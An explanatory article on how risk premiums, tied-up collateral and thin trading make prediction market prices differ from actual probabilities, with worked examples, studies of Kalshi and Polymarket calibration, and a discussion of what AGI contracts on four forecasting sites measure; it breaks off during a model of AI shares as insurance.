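# Risk-neutral probability: how to read prediction market prices on AGI and human extinction

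## What is a risk-neutral probability?

In finance, the risk-neutral probability of an event is its actual probability reweighted by how much a dollar is worth to traders if the event happens, compared with if it doesn't. Market prices follow the reweighted number, which matters to anyone who takes forecasts from prediction markets. These are exchanges where people trade contracts on elections, inflation or the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). The two probabilities are nearly equal for many questions, but they can differ greatly when the event would make a whole society much richer or poorer.

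### The event contract

A YES contract on an event pays $1 if the event happens by a stated date and nothing otherwise. A NO contract pays $1 if the event doesn't happen by that date and nothing if it does. Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, both list these contracts. If YES trades at 30 cents, most people read the price as a 30% chance that the event will happen. The reasoning is that a contract with a 30% chance of paying $1 pays 30 cents on average, so traders who think the event is more likely than that will buy, and those who think it is less likely will sell, until the price settles at 30 cents.

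That reading needs strong assumptions. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026), a study of Kalshi's contracts on economic data, lists them: risk neutrality, common priors, competitive trading, no fees and enough liquidity. Common priors means that traders start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have since learned. With enough liquidity, one order barely moves the price because many people are ready to trade. Risk neutrality matters most here. A risk-neutral trader cares only about the average payout and values a dollar the same in every circumstance, which real traders mostly don't do.

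Prices must also be corrected for time, because money that arrives in two years is worth less than money today. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) therefore describes prediction market prices as "discounted probabilities", with a discount that also accounts for the collateral real exchanges hold until a contract settles.

### Two corrections

The actual probability, p, is the chance of the event given the available evidence. Finance texts call it the physical probability. The ratio k is the value of an extra dollar to traders if the event happens, divided by its value if the event does not happen. When k is 1.5, an extra dollar is worth 50% more to traders if the event happens than if it does not.

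A trader who compares YES with NO should then count the YES payout as p × k and the NO payout as 1 − p. These two weights do not add up to one, so the last step is to divide by their sum, which gives the risk-neutral probability q:

q = pk / (pk + 1 − p)

Equivalently, the risk-neutral odds are the actual odds multiplied by k. For any number of outcomes, the risk-neutral probability of each is its actual probability times the marginal utility of consumption in that outcome (the benefit of having slightly more to spend), divided by the sum of these products over all outcomes (Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues, 2015, *Market-Based Probabilities*).

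The discount factor, D, is today's value of a dollar guaranteed to be paid on the settlement date. In a market without fees or other frictions, the price of YES is D × q, where q is the risk-neutral probability of YES. Portnaya (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Match Option Prices?*, uses this formula for the frictionless price of a Polymarket contract on Bitcoin, multiplying an interest-rate discount by the risk-neutral probability that Bitcoin ends above a threshold.

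Suppose an event has an actual probability of 20%, the contract settles in two years, and interest is 4% a year. The discount factor D is then 1/1.04², or about 0.925.

| Value of a dollar if the event happens (k) | Risk-neutral probability (q) | Price of YES today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 27% | 25 cents |
| 1 | 20% | 18 cents |
| 0.5 | 11% | 10 cents |

So the same 20% chance can sell for 25 cents or for 10. D lowers the prices of YES and NO in the same proportion, because the discount for waiting is the same whether or not the event happens, while a k above 1 raises the price of YES and lowers the price of NO. In this idealised market, one YES and one NO together pay a dollar whatever happens, so together they cost D, about 92 cents. Anyone can work out D from the price of such a pair or of a government bond, but k can't be observed in this way. The risk premium is the part of the gap between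 price and actual probability that comes from k.

The value of k depends on how the event would change traders' wealth. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to a person who is twice as rich. If so, k is 0.5 for an event that leaves traders twice as rich as they would otherwise have been, and 1.5 for an event that leaves them a third poorer. For a football match, k is close to 1 because hardly anyone's wealth depends on the score. The forum post *Risk Premiums vs Prediction Markets* argues that in markets on coin flips and sport, enough traders are indifferent to the risk, or have enough money, to push the price towards the participants' best estimate.

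House insurance shows the other case. Take a $400,000 house with a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in a year. The expected payout on a policy is $400, and a household may knowingly pay $600 for it. The household has not misjudged the chance of fire. It pays extra because the cheque would arrive just when it had lost its home, and a dollar then would matter far more than a dollar in an ordinary year. Feldman and colleagues say the same of floods and job loss, against which people will pay a lot to insure even when they think the loss highly unlikely. Buying a contract for this reason, at a price known to be poor on average, is hedging demand. Anyone who took the $600 premium for a forecast would put the risk of fire at 1.5 in 1,000. (Some of the extra $200 covers the insurer's costs and profit, so not all of it measures k.)

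How far hedging demand moves a price also depends on whether sellers can spread the risk. Fires mostly strike one house at a time, so an insurer with many customers can pool the risk, and competition keeps premiums near the expected payout. If a loss would strike everyone at once, sellers can bear it no better than buyers can, so the price stays well above the expected payout.

### Why the weights exist, and what they conceal

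The formula above was derived from traders' preferences. In finance theory, the same weights also follow from the weaker assumption that nobody can make a riskless profit by trading one set of claims against another. Such a profit is called an arbitrage, and traders who spot one trade on it until it disappears.

A state price is the price of a contract that pays $1 in one particular outcome and nothing otherwise. Kenneth Arrow introduced such contracts into economics. Each must cost more than zero, or buyers would get a chance at $1 for free. A set of contracts covering every possible outcome pays exactly $1, so the set must cost D. Dividing each price by D gives positive numbers that sum to one, which is all that mathematics requires of probabilities. These numbers can also be used to price every other claim. For example, a claim that pays $3 if the event happens and $1 if it does not has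 the same payoff as three YES contracts and one NO contract. In the example with k at 1.5, that bundle costs about $1.43. If the claim sold for $1.50, a trader could sell it, buy the bundle and keep seven cents without risk. *Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing* (Chen and Kay, 2026) describes risk-neutral probabilities as normalised state prices, which need not match how often anything happens.

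A standard model of a stock, which Chen and Kay trace to Cox, Ross and Rubinstein, shows that a risk-neutral probability can be calculated without knowing the actual chance of the event. Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $120 or $90 in a year, interest is zero, and a contract pays $1 if the share rises and nothing if it falls. A trader can get the same payoffs by borrowing $3 and adding 33 cents of their own to buy one-thirtieth of a share for $3.33. If the share rises, the holding is worth $4 and the trader has $1 after repaying the loan. If it falls, the holding is worth $3 and the trader has nothing left after repaying the loan. The contract must therefore also cost 33 cents, which makes the risk-neutral probability of a rise one third.

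That chance could be 50% with k at 0.5, or 40% with k at 0.75. Both pairs give one third, so you can't tell from the price alone which is right. Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman (2014) explain in *Misspecified Recovery* that every state price is the product of a probability and a discount for that state, so even a full set of prices leaves more unknowns than equations. For the earlier contract at 30 cents, with the same two years and 4% interest, q is 32% after the correction for D. The actual probability is then 24% if k is 1.5 and 49% if k is 0.5.

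An analyst needs more than prices to separate the two. A long record of how often comparable events happened can supply p, and k can then be calculated from the price. The analyst can instead make an assumption about how the value of money varies. Stephen Ross showed in 2013 that one such assumption is enough to recover the probabilities from prices. Borovička and colleagues reply that this assumption rules out a lasting component of risk that several standard economic models contain and that the evidence suggests is large. They argue that the recovered probabilities would therefore differ substantially from the actual ones. For an event with no track record, that leaves only a judgement about k.

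### A measured case: corporate defaults

Company bonds have a track record, because rating agencies count how many companies default. A bond that might default sells for less than a safe one, and from the discount an analyst can work out the default probability that would justify the price for a risk-neutral buyer. *Editor's Letter* (Ong, 2005, *Journal of Credit Risk*) compares the two figures for companies that start with an A rating, which marks them as fairly safe. The rating agency Moody's estimated that about 0.9% of them default within seven years, while bond prices implied about 8.6%. *Bond prices, default probabilities and risk premiums* (Hull, Predescu and White), the article Ong was introducing, likewise puts the implied probability for a seven-year A-rated bond at almost ten times the historical one.

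If the whole gap came from the value of money, k would be about 10, but part of the gap compensates buyers because bonds are hard to sell quickly. *Corporate Credit Risk Premia* (Berndt, Douglas and colleagues, 2018) instead uses credit default swaps, which work like insurance on a bond and are less affected by illiquidity. It covers 505 US companies between 2002 and 2015 and replaces the historical averages with default probabilities estimated for each company at the time. For companies with the top rating, Aaa, the median premium was 1.4 times the expected loss, on top of the expected loss itself. For those rated Ba, just below investment grade, it was 4.0 times. Buyers of protection therefore paid roughly two and a half to five times the expected payout, and illiquidity still accounts for some of that.

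The premium also varied widely over time. For the median company, it was 0.75 times the expected loss in March 2005 and 9.7 times in January 2009, during the financial crisis. Defaults cluster in bad times, when investors' other holdings have also lost value, so investors pay more for protection that pays out then. This means nobody can measure k once and apply it as a fixed correction. If the price of default protection doubles, default may have become more likely, or investors may have become more anxious to have money if it happens.

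### Which number a decision-maker needs

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, argued that a risk-neutral probability is better than a plain forecast for many decisions. For years the bank published risk-neutral probabilities for inflation, share prices and other assets, calling them market-based probabilities.

Feldman and colleagues assume that a policymaker should weigh possible futures as the households affected would. For example, a small drainage scheme might save households $3.50 in a flood and cost them $1 if there is none. If the chance of a flood is 20% and money is worth 1.5 times as much to households in a flood (k = 1.5), the risk-neutral probability of a flood is 27%. The scheme loses 10 cents on average when weighted by the actual probability, but gains 23 cents when weighted by the risk-neutral one. The households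 would want the scheme, and a policymaker using the risk-neutral probability would reach the same answer without having to know p or k separately. Feldman and colleagues respond to the complaint that market-based probabilities forecast badly by arguing that the usual scoring of forecasts ignores how much is at stake in each outcome. The Minneapolis Fed's *Optimal Outlooks* applies the same weighting to a supervisor's decision about whether banks may pay dividends. The money would be missed most if markets later came under strain, so that future deserves extra weight.

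The argument is sound provided that households can trade claims on all the outcomes that matter and that prices reflect the people whose welfare is at issue. Feldman and colleagues concede that few households trade options, and that trading in extreme outcomes is so thin that the bank had to extrapolate their prices.

Roc Armenter of the Philadelphia Fed added two more conditions. One is that the decision must be a small adjustment, because k describes the value of one more dollar and a large project changes k itself. *On the Use of Market-Based Probabilities for Policy Decisions* (Armenter, 2015) illustrates this with a dam. The chance of rain is 5% whether or not the dam is built. Without the dam, households have an income of 1 if it rains and 5 if it does not. The dam would raise their income by 9.5 if it rains, through irrigation, and lower it by 0.5 if it does not. On Armenter's assumptions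 about preferences, the households are better off with the dam. But if they expect it to be built, they expect to be rich when it rains, so the risk-neutral probability of rain is only about 2% and the calculation goes against building. If they expect no dam, the risk-neutral probability is about 21% and the calculation favours building.

Armenter's other condition is that the benefits be worth a definite sum of money to the people who receive them. Where a policy's benefits are separate from consumption, the correct calculation uses the actual probability without the marginal value of a dollar. Armenter shows that converting such benefits into dollars gives the right weights only if the policymaker already knows the best policy. Armenter still expects prices to mislead in only a minority of cases, but human extinction is surely one of them, because nobody would be left to value a dollar.

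## How far do prediction market prices depart from probabilities?

Prediction markets have a good record on elections. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) cites a comparison of the Iowa Electronic Markets, an exchange for election contracts, with 964 polls from five US presidential elections. The market was closer to the result 74% of the time. That record doesn't settle what a price measures, and economists have disagreed about whether it should equal even traders' average belief.

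### Prices and average beliefs

In 2004 Charles Manski showed that a price can be far from traders' average belief. In his model, traders are risk neutral and each spends a fixed budget on whichever side they think is underpriced. Suppose YES costs 33 cents and NO costs 67. A dollar buys twice as many YES contracts as NO contracts, so the numbers of contracts match only if twice as many traders buy NO. The price therefore implies that two thirds of traders put the chance below 33% and one third put it above. It doesn't show how far below or above, so the average belief of all traders could be anything from about 11% to 55%.

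Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that cautious people don't bet everything on a small difference of opinion. They gave traders logarithmic utility, the assumption behind the earlier values of k (twice the wealth, half the value of a dollar). At price P, a trader with wealth w who believes the chance is b then buys

w(b − P) / (P(1 − P))

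A negative order for YES contracts means buying NO. Each order is proportional to b − P, the trader's belief minus the price, so the orders balance when P equals the average belief, with richer traders counting for more.

With other attitudes to risk, the price only approximates traders' average belief. Wolfers and Zitzewitz simulated several and found that the price was typically within a percentage point of the average belief when beliefs covered a range of 10 points. The gap grew when traders disagreed more, and it was widest for prices near zero or $1. On the eve of the 2004 US election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls found that about 62% of the public expected him to win. Every combination of risk attitude and belief distribution that Wolfers and Zitzewitz fitted to those two numbers implied an average belief between 54% and 59%.

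*Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (He and Treich, 2017) proves that the price equals traders' average belief for every distribution of beliefs only if utility is logarithmic. When beliefs are symmetric around their average, traders who are less risk-averse than this pull prices towards 50 cents, so prices overstate the chance of unlikely events and understate the chance of likely ones, which economists call the favourite-longshot bias. Traders who are more risk-averse produce the opposite bias.

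### When the event changes traders' wealth

All of these results assume that traders have nothing else riding on the event. Wolfers and Zitzewitz state that the event affects wealth only through the contract itself, so "there is no hedging motive for trading the contract". He and Treich assume the same for their theorem, then drop the assumption in a remark. Suppose that traders have logarithmic utility and equal wealth w, that their average belief is b, and that each gains an amount Δ if the event happens (negative for a loss). The price is then

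P = wb / (w + Δ(1 − b))

This is the formula for the risk-neutral probability, with k equal to w/(w + Δ) and the average belief in place of p.

He and Treich show that the price equals traders' average belief if their stakes in the event average zero and are unrelated to their beliefs. An election may come close to that, since some traders would do better under one candidate and some under the other. An event that made nearly everyone richer, or nearly everyone poorer, would not, because the gains or losses would not cancel.

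How much the risk premium matters depends on who supplies most of the money. Forum commenters often argue that it is negligible because most prediction market traders are speculators with no exposure to the event. That is surely right for a football match. The argument is weaker for an event that would affect the whole economy, because speculators have jobs and savings too, so k can differ from 1 even for a trader who isn't trying to hedge. But someone who bets fifty dollars for fun probably ignores this exposure.

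Sports markets come close to a test of prices without traders' exposure to the outcome or a long wait for payment. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi 2026) analysed 23 million trades in Kalshi's basketball, baseball and ice hockey contracts from March to May 2026. During most of a game, prices closely matched how often teams went on to win. In the last ten minutes they did not, and hockey teams priced at 10 to 40 cents almost never won. Moshrefi interprets this as demand for insurance from traders holding losing positions, but allows for other causes. However, that demand would make contracts on the leading team too expensive, and they were too cheap. Some of the pattern may come from sorting trades by when the game actually ended. A late equaliser sends a game into overtime, so trades made just before the equaliser no longer fall in the last ten minutes. The trades that remain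 in that period come mostly from games in which the trailing team failed to come back.

### What tied-up money does to a price

In a frictionless market, a YES and a NO contract together cost D, today's price of a dollar paid at settlement. On Kalshi and Polymarket they cost $1, because the exchange takes a dollar of collateral for each pair and holds it until settlement. If that dollar earns nothing, the two prices can't both be discounted for the wait.

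Take an event that leaves traders' wealth alone, so that k is 1. YES is worth pD today, and buying it pays only if it costs less than that. NO is worth (1 − p)D and costs $1 minus the price of YES, so buying NO pays only when YES costs more than 1 − (1 − p)D. At any price between the two, neither purchase earns what the trader could get elsewhere, and nobody who holds to settlement gains by correcting the price. The width of this range is 1 − D whatever the probability. (If k is not 1, q takes the place of p.)

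With a required return of 4% a year, these YES prices can persist:

| Actual probability | Settles in 1 year | Settles in 4 years | Settles in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 to 6 cents | 2 to 16 cents | 1 to 34 cents |
| 10% | 10 to 13 cents | 9 to 23 cents | 7 to 39 cents |
| 50% | 48 to 52 cents | 43 to 57 cents | 34 to 66 cents |

For a 50% event, the range is centred on the true probability. For a 2% event, almost all of the range lies above 2%, so prices tend to overstate the probability of unlikely, long-dated events. Antweiler explained why prices err in this direction in a 2012 analysis, which Maresca summarises. If a contract worth 20 cents sells for 18, a YES buyer makes 11% on average. If it sells for 22, a NO buyer puts up 78 cents to make the same two cents, a return of less than 3%. Over a long wait, 11% may still attract buyers when 3% does not, so traders correct prices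 that are too low more readily than prices that are too high.

The range shows which wrong prices can persist, but someone has to pay a wrong price before it can persist. The range also depends on traders holding their contracts until settlement. A trader who expects the error to disappear within weeks can buy NO and sell it once the price corrects.

### The return of Jesus Christ

In March 2025 Polymarket opened a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. If the actual probability is zero, the range above is 0 to 1 − D, and none of the YES price comes from a forecast. YES reached 5 cents within days and then settled near 3 cents, which is about the value of 1 − D with nine months to go and a required return of 4% a year.

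Eric Neyman's *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* (2025) explains why nobody pushed down the price of a bet on Christ's return. A trader could have won over $13,000 by betting against it, but would have had to lock up more than $1 million until the end of the year for a return of about 1%. NO later traded near 96 cents for months. Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) reports about $3.3 million in bets over the year. Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* (2026) explains that the 5.5% is the annualised return for people who bought NO in April. That was more than US Treasury bills paid, so traders evidently wanted a higher return for keeping money on Polymarket.

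Neyman doubted that many YES buyers were believers, jokers or gamblers on a mistaken resolution, and preferred a theory from Jesse Richardson, a Polymarket trader, that they were betting on a later shortage of cash. If an election or a war drew attention to other contracts, holders of NO would sell at a loss to get their money back. That would raise the price of YES, perhaps to 6 cents, and YES holders could sell at a profit even if the event had become no more likely.

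Neyman's evidence comes from the 2024 US election. In late October, contracts on Kamala Harris winning Kentucky and Donald Trump winning Massachusetts each traded at about 0.3 cents. On election day both prices rose to about 1.5 cents. News that helped one candidate should have hurt the other, so a need for cash among traders in both markets explains the joint rise better than new information does. A reply to Neyman's post gives a second cause, which it attributes to a trader who knew the largest YES holders. Polymarket pays people to keep buy and sell orders open, and at prices this extreme they earn the reward only if they post both.

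The contract's successor, on a return before 2027, moved for a still odder reason. Edelstein (2026), in *When Derivatives Distort The Odds On Polymarket, Fake News Follows*, describes how YES rose from about 2.5 cents to 4.7 in February 2026. Polymarket had opened a side market on whether the price would be above 5 cents on a certain day, and people holding that bet bought YES to push it there. The economist Rajiv Sethi commented that the movements had "nothing to do with the aggregation of information". Heavy trading hasn't removed the effect. By December 2026 the contract had drawn more than $70 million in volume, and YES had spent most of the year between 1 and 4 cents, according to Parry (2026), in *Why is "Will Jesus Christ return" a Polymarket bet?*

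### Measuring the discount

In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Jonas Gebele and Florian Matthes used near-certain contracts like this one to estimate D on Polymarket. They chose contracts in which one side stayed at 90 cents or more for a week and did not later collapse. For each length of time before settlement, they took the highest prices in this group, reasoning that these reflected the least doubt about the outcome, and treated the shortfall from $1 as the cost of waiting. The implied return averaged 3.1%, 4.4% or 6.9% a year, depending on how close to the top price they set the cutoff.

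They then tested how much of the mispricing this cost explains. Across 154,298 daily prices of 90 cents or more in 4,273 markets, prices were about 6 cents further below the eventual payout for each extra year to settlement. Dividing prices by the estimated D reduced this horizon effect by 48% to 88%. The reduction was 56% to 93% when they estimated D from one set of events and applied it to another, so the result does not come only from fitting D to the data it was tested on.

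The higher figures need more caution than the lower ones, because any real doubt about the outcomes of the chosen contracts makes the estimate of D too small. The correction then removes the effect of that doubt as well as the effect of waiting. The correction also does much less outside the near-certain group. For prices more than 180 days from settlement in the wider sample, it removed about 20% of the calibration error and improved overall forecast accuracy by less than 1%. Gebele and Matthes attribute the discount to forgone interest, traders' wish for ready cash and the risk that the platform fails or rules wrongly, but they don't separate these effects. They allow that the favourite-longshot bias may also affect prices.

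Their best evidence for the mechanism comes from a feature of Polymarket. In some contests with several candidates, a trader who holds NO on many of them can turn most of the position back into cash before settlement. With eight candidates, a near-certain NO that would otherwise trade 4 cents below $1 should trade only about 0.6 cents below it. NO prices in these markets are in fact closer to $1, and more so when there are more candidates.

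Near-certain contracts on Kalshi also trade closer to $1 than those on Polymarket, which fits Kalshi's policy of paying interest on collateral. But the exchanges also differ in their users, fees, liquidity and resolution procedures, as Gebele and Matthes acknowledge, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

### Paying interest on positions

Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket did the same for selected long-dated markets in September 2025. If the interest matched the return that traders require, the range of mispricings they leave uncorrected would disappear. Too few long contracts had resolved by February 2026 to measure the effect, so Maresca simulated it.

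Each simulated market had ten traders, all run by the language model GPT-5.2 and told to tolerate either high or medium risk. Each trader saw 200 random draws based on the event's true probability, which was 5% or 95%. They traded for ten rounds and could put leftover cash into a safe asset paying 4% a year or a riskier one with an expected return of 10%. Maresca varied the wait and the interest and ran 100 sessions of each combination.

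| Wait and interest | Average error of final price | Share of wealth in contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Four days, no interest | 2.0 points | 75% |
| Four days, interest | 2.0 points | 74% |
| Two years, no interest | 2.8 points | 17% |
| Two years, interest | 2.1 points | 62% |

The longer wait added 0.72 points to the error, and interest removed about 83% of that. Since every trader had equally good information at both horizons, Maresca can attribute the difference to the returns traders gave up. The effect on participation was far larger than the effect on price.

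An error of 0.72 points is much smaller than the 6 points that Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model predicts, or the 4.7 to 10.9 points that Page and Clemen found in contracts with more than 100 days to run on Intrade, a defunct exchange. Maresca suggests that earlier work overstated the problem, but the simulation may instead have left out the people who cause it. Prices up to about 12 cents could have persisted for a 5% event with a two-year wait, but all ten traders had good evidence and none bought YES for fun, out of conviction, or to resell in a cash shortage. The simulation is better evidence that paying interest keeps informed traders in a long-dated market than that real prices there are nearly right.

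### Errors too large for waiting to explain

Calibration studies cover the whole range of prices, but it is hard to identify causes from them. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026), the largest, covers 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. Le fits a slope that equals 1 when prices match the frequency of events and exceeds 1 when prices are too close to 50 cents. On Kalshi, the average slope rises from 0.99 in the final hour to 1.32 for trades more than a month before resolution. This is consistent with the effect of tied-up money, which would push prices toward 50 cents.

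Political contracts stand out on both exchanges. On Kalshi, they have slopes of about 1.8 between two days and a month before resolution. At that slope, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a chance of about 83%. The wait for payment can't explain a 13-point gap a week before resolution, because a week's interest at 4% a year is less than a tenth of a cent on the dollar. Risk is also a poor general explanation, because sports contracts more than a month from resolution have a slope of 1.74, although their k should be close to 1.

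Le does not identify a cause for the distortion in political prices. On Kalshi, large political trades were made at more distorted prices than small ones, which is odd if large traders are better informed, but the pattern is not reliable on Polymarket. Contracts on the same election tend to resolve together, so millions of trades provide far fewer independent tests, and Le estimates that roughly half of the variation in slopes is noise. The political distortion remains after adjusting for that noise. If the result is taken at face value and only the slope is used, a political contract priced at 10 cents, with more than a month until resolution, corresponds to a chance of about 2%.

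## What do the prices of AGI contracts measure?

AGI contracts take years to settle, attract little money and concern an event that could change almost everyone's income, so every distortion described so far could affect them. People also disagree about what would count as AGI, a problem that election contracts don't have. The four best-known forecasting sites each handle this disagreement differently, and they don't all offer forecasters the same rewards.

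### Four sites and their questions

Kalshi's contract pays YES holders "If OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI" by the stated date, according to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page for people who trade Kalshi's contracts through a digital wallet. OpenAI is also the source that verifies the announcement. In April 2026 the prices implied a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. At face value, the chance of an announcement would be about 13% in each year from 2027 to 2029, if none had come earlier.

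Polymarket's version for 2025 had slightly broader terms. According to Struct, a site that records Polymarket trades, YES would pay if OpenAI "or an official representative of the company" announced by the end of the year that it had created AGI, and a consensus of credible reporting could also settle the contract. No announcement came, and YES sold for a tenth of a cent in the last trades. In late 2025 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in 2026.

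People on Manifold trade with play money, and new users start with 1,000 units. The site's main AGI market, *AGI When?*, resolves to the year in which an AI exists that can pass a high-quality, adversarial Turing test. In such a test, judges hold typed conversations with an AI and with people, and try hard to tell which is which. In March 2026 the expected year was 2038.

Metaculus forecasters submit probabilities or dates and earn points for accuracy, with no trading. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reproduces the leaderboard of a Metaculus tournament, which ranks people and bots by their points. The main AGI question is when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". A single system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and audio, do well on set tests of knowledge and programming, and have general robotic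 abilities. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast from about 1,900 people was 8 November 2030, and the middle half of the distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

| Site | What has to happen | What forecasters can win | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | Money | 44% before 2030 (April 2026) |
| Polymarket | OpenAI or its representative announces that it has created AGI | Money | 11% to 15% for 2026 (late 2025) |
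| Manifold | An AI exists that can pass a high-quality Turing test | Play money | Expected year 2038 (March 2026) |
| Metaculus | One system passes several tests, and someone announces it | Points | Median November 2030 (second half of 2026) |

Only the first two sites produce a risk-neutral probability in any useful sense. Suppose a forecaster submits a probability r and scores ln(r) if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it doesn't, which is a simple form of the logarithmic scoring that Metaculus uses. A forecaster who believes the chance is p gets the highest expected score by submitting r = p. If points were worth k times as much in the world where the event happens, the best submission would instead be the risk-neutral probability. But someone who loses a job to AI can't pay rent with points or play money, so neither should become much more valuable in that world. On Metaculus and Manifold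 k should therefore be close to 1, and an odd figure there needs some other explanation.

### Announcements, tests and AGI

OpenAI's launch of its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026 showed how much can depend on a contract's wording. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", but *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not officially declare that it had built AGI. Speaking to reporters, Brockman left it to readers to decide whether the model qualified, then added: "For me personally, I do think we're there" (Reece, 2026, *Reaching AGI*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said flatly that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

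Under terms like Polymarket's, the president of OpenAI would presumably count as an official representative. It is much less clear whether a personal opinion counts as the company announcing that it has created AGI. Huang's statement was plainer, but he doesn't speak for OpenAI. Anyone who bought YES in April was partly betting on how an exchange would rule on remarks like these.

Even a clear announcement is a different event from AGI. OpenAI could announce AGI for publicity while most researchers disagreed, and YES would pay. It could also build AGI and avoid the word for legal or political reasons, or a rival could get there first, and YES would pay nothing. The chance of an announcement is therefore a sum of two parts:

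P(announcement) = P(AGI) × P(announcement if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(announcement if no AGI)

Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2030, and OpenAI has a 60% chance of announcing AGI if it arrives and a 28% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of an announcement is then 44%. It is also 44% if AGI has only a 20% chance of arriving, and the chance of an announcement is 80% if it arrives and 35% if it doesn't. A trader could therefore know the exact chance of an announcement and still not know whether AGI was likely.

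An announcement contract may also attract people who know the company's plans. The Information reported that companies were scrambling to stop employees from betting on prediction markets with confidential information. An OpenAI employee who used the date of a planned press release to trade would make the price a better forecast of the press release but would reveal little about AGI.

A test of ability doesn't depend on one company's choice of words, but somebody has to run it. One trader on Manifold's Turing test market sold their whole position because a pass seemed to require both a person willing to organise the test and a leading model trained to deceive people about being an AI, which the big developers have reasons not to build. An earlier comment there cites an experiment in which people picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Traders objected that the conversations lasted five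 minutes, when the suggested criteria call for two hours or more. These doubts may explain why the market's expected year moved back from 2031 in Manifold's figures for April 2025 to 2038 by March 2026, even though AI had improved a great deal in between.

Test results also depend on the set-up. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, when run with the organisers' standard software. It scored 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. A contract that paid out if a model scored above 90% would need to specify which score counts.

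Metaculus gives the clearest measure of how much the choice of criteria matters, because it has forecasts for two levels of AI and neither involves money. One question is about when the first general AI system will arrive, and the other is about the first "weakly general" system, which has to meet a lower bar. The medians were November 2030 and September 2027, just over three years apart, with almost the same number of forecasters on each. Earlier in 2026 they had been February 2033 and June 2028, more than four and a half years apart. A headline about when forecasters expect AGI could be based on either question.

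Two headline figures may not be comparable even when the questions are worded identically. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus question and its criteria. Its 23 traders gave a mean year of 2036, but Metaculus reports a median. A small chance of a date far in the future raises a mean a lot and a median hardly at all, and the Manifold version allows dates up to 2100. A trader on the Turing test market once noticed that its headline year was 2031 even though the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%, which put the median at 2029 or earlier. Manifold traders and Metaculus forecasters may therefore disagree by much less than the several years between their headline figures.

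### How much money is behind the prices

Polymarket's 2025 contract on an OpenAI announcement drew a total of $358,000 in trading from about 1,000 traders, according to Struct. The average transaction was less than $70, and one of the last was for 20 cents. The Information reported that traders bet nearly $10 million on a single OpenAI model release, about 28 times as much.

Trading volume also overstates the money behind a price at any one time, because a contract that changes hands five times adds to the volume five times. Open interest is a better measure and can be far smaller. In a market of this size, one confident trader with a few thousand dollars can probably move the price, and anyone who thinks the new price is wrong can't earn much by correcting it. A change of three or four cents in an AGI contract may therefore reflect one trader's opinion.

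### Which way would a risk premium push?

Suppose all these problems were solved, and Kalshi's April price of 44 cents were a true risk-neutral probability, with no discount for time. The formula for q can be rearranged to give the actual probability:

p = q / (q + k(1 − q))

If a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to traders in the world where OpenAI announces AGI as in the world where it doesn't, the actual probability of an announcement is 34%. If a dollar is worth half as much, the probability is 61%. To choose between these estimates, an analyst has to know whether AGI would make the people who trade these contracts poorer or richer.

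Someone who lives on a salary that AI could replace has reason to fear AGI. For that person, YES works like insurance and may be worth buying at 44 cents even if the chance of AGI is only 34%. AGI would probably make someone with large holdings in AI companies rich, and another dollar would then matter little. That investor needs money more if AI disappoints and the shares fall, so NO is the useful hedge. Buying NO pushes the price of YES below the actual probability.

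Forecasts on Metaculus suggest that both groups could be large. The median forecasts for five years after AGI are that 39.7% of the working-age US population will have jobs, compared with roughly 60% in the mid-2020s, and that the world economy will grow by 7.4% a year, more than twice the recent rate. Only 28 people had answered the first question and 35 the second, and the middle half of the employment forecasts ran from 17.7% to 55.6%. An economy that grows quickly while employing far fewer people would move income from workers to owners. Many people are both, and a programmer whose pension is invested in technology shares might not know whether they would gain or lose overall.

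### Chen's model of AI shares as insurance

In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, models what happens to share prices when advances in AI leave the typical investor worse off. In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden leap in what AI can produce. Total consumption then rises by 50%, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less than before. The rest goes to people who own private stakes in AI, such as founders' shares, which the household can't buy.

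Chen sets the household's risk aversion at 4, so the value of an extra dollar is proportional to consumption to the power of −4. After a 25% fall in consumption, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much (0.75⁻⁴). A singularity with an actual probability of 1% a year therefore has a risk-neutral probability of about 3%.

Shares in listed AI companies pay off well in that situation. In the model, these companies pay 15% of all dividends before a singularity and 32% after it. Their dividends more than triple, while those of other companies rise by 20%. Households bid up AI shares because the extra income would arrive when they most needed it. The table gives the price of each kind of share as a multiple of its yearly dividend, leaving out any chance that the singularity kills everyone.

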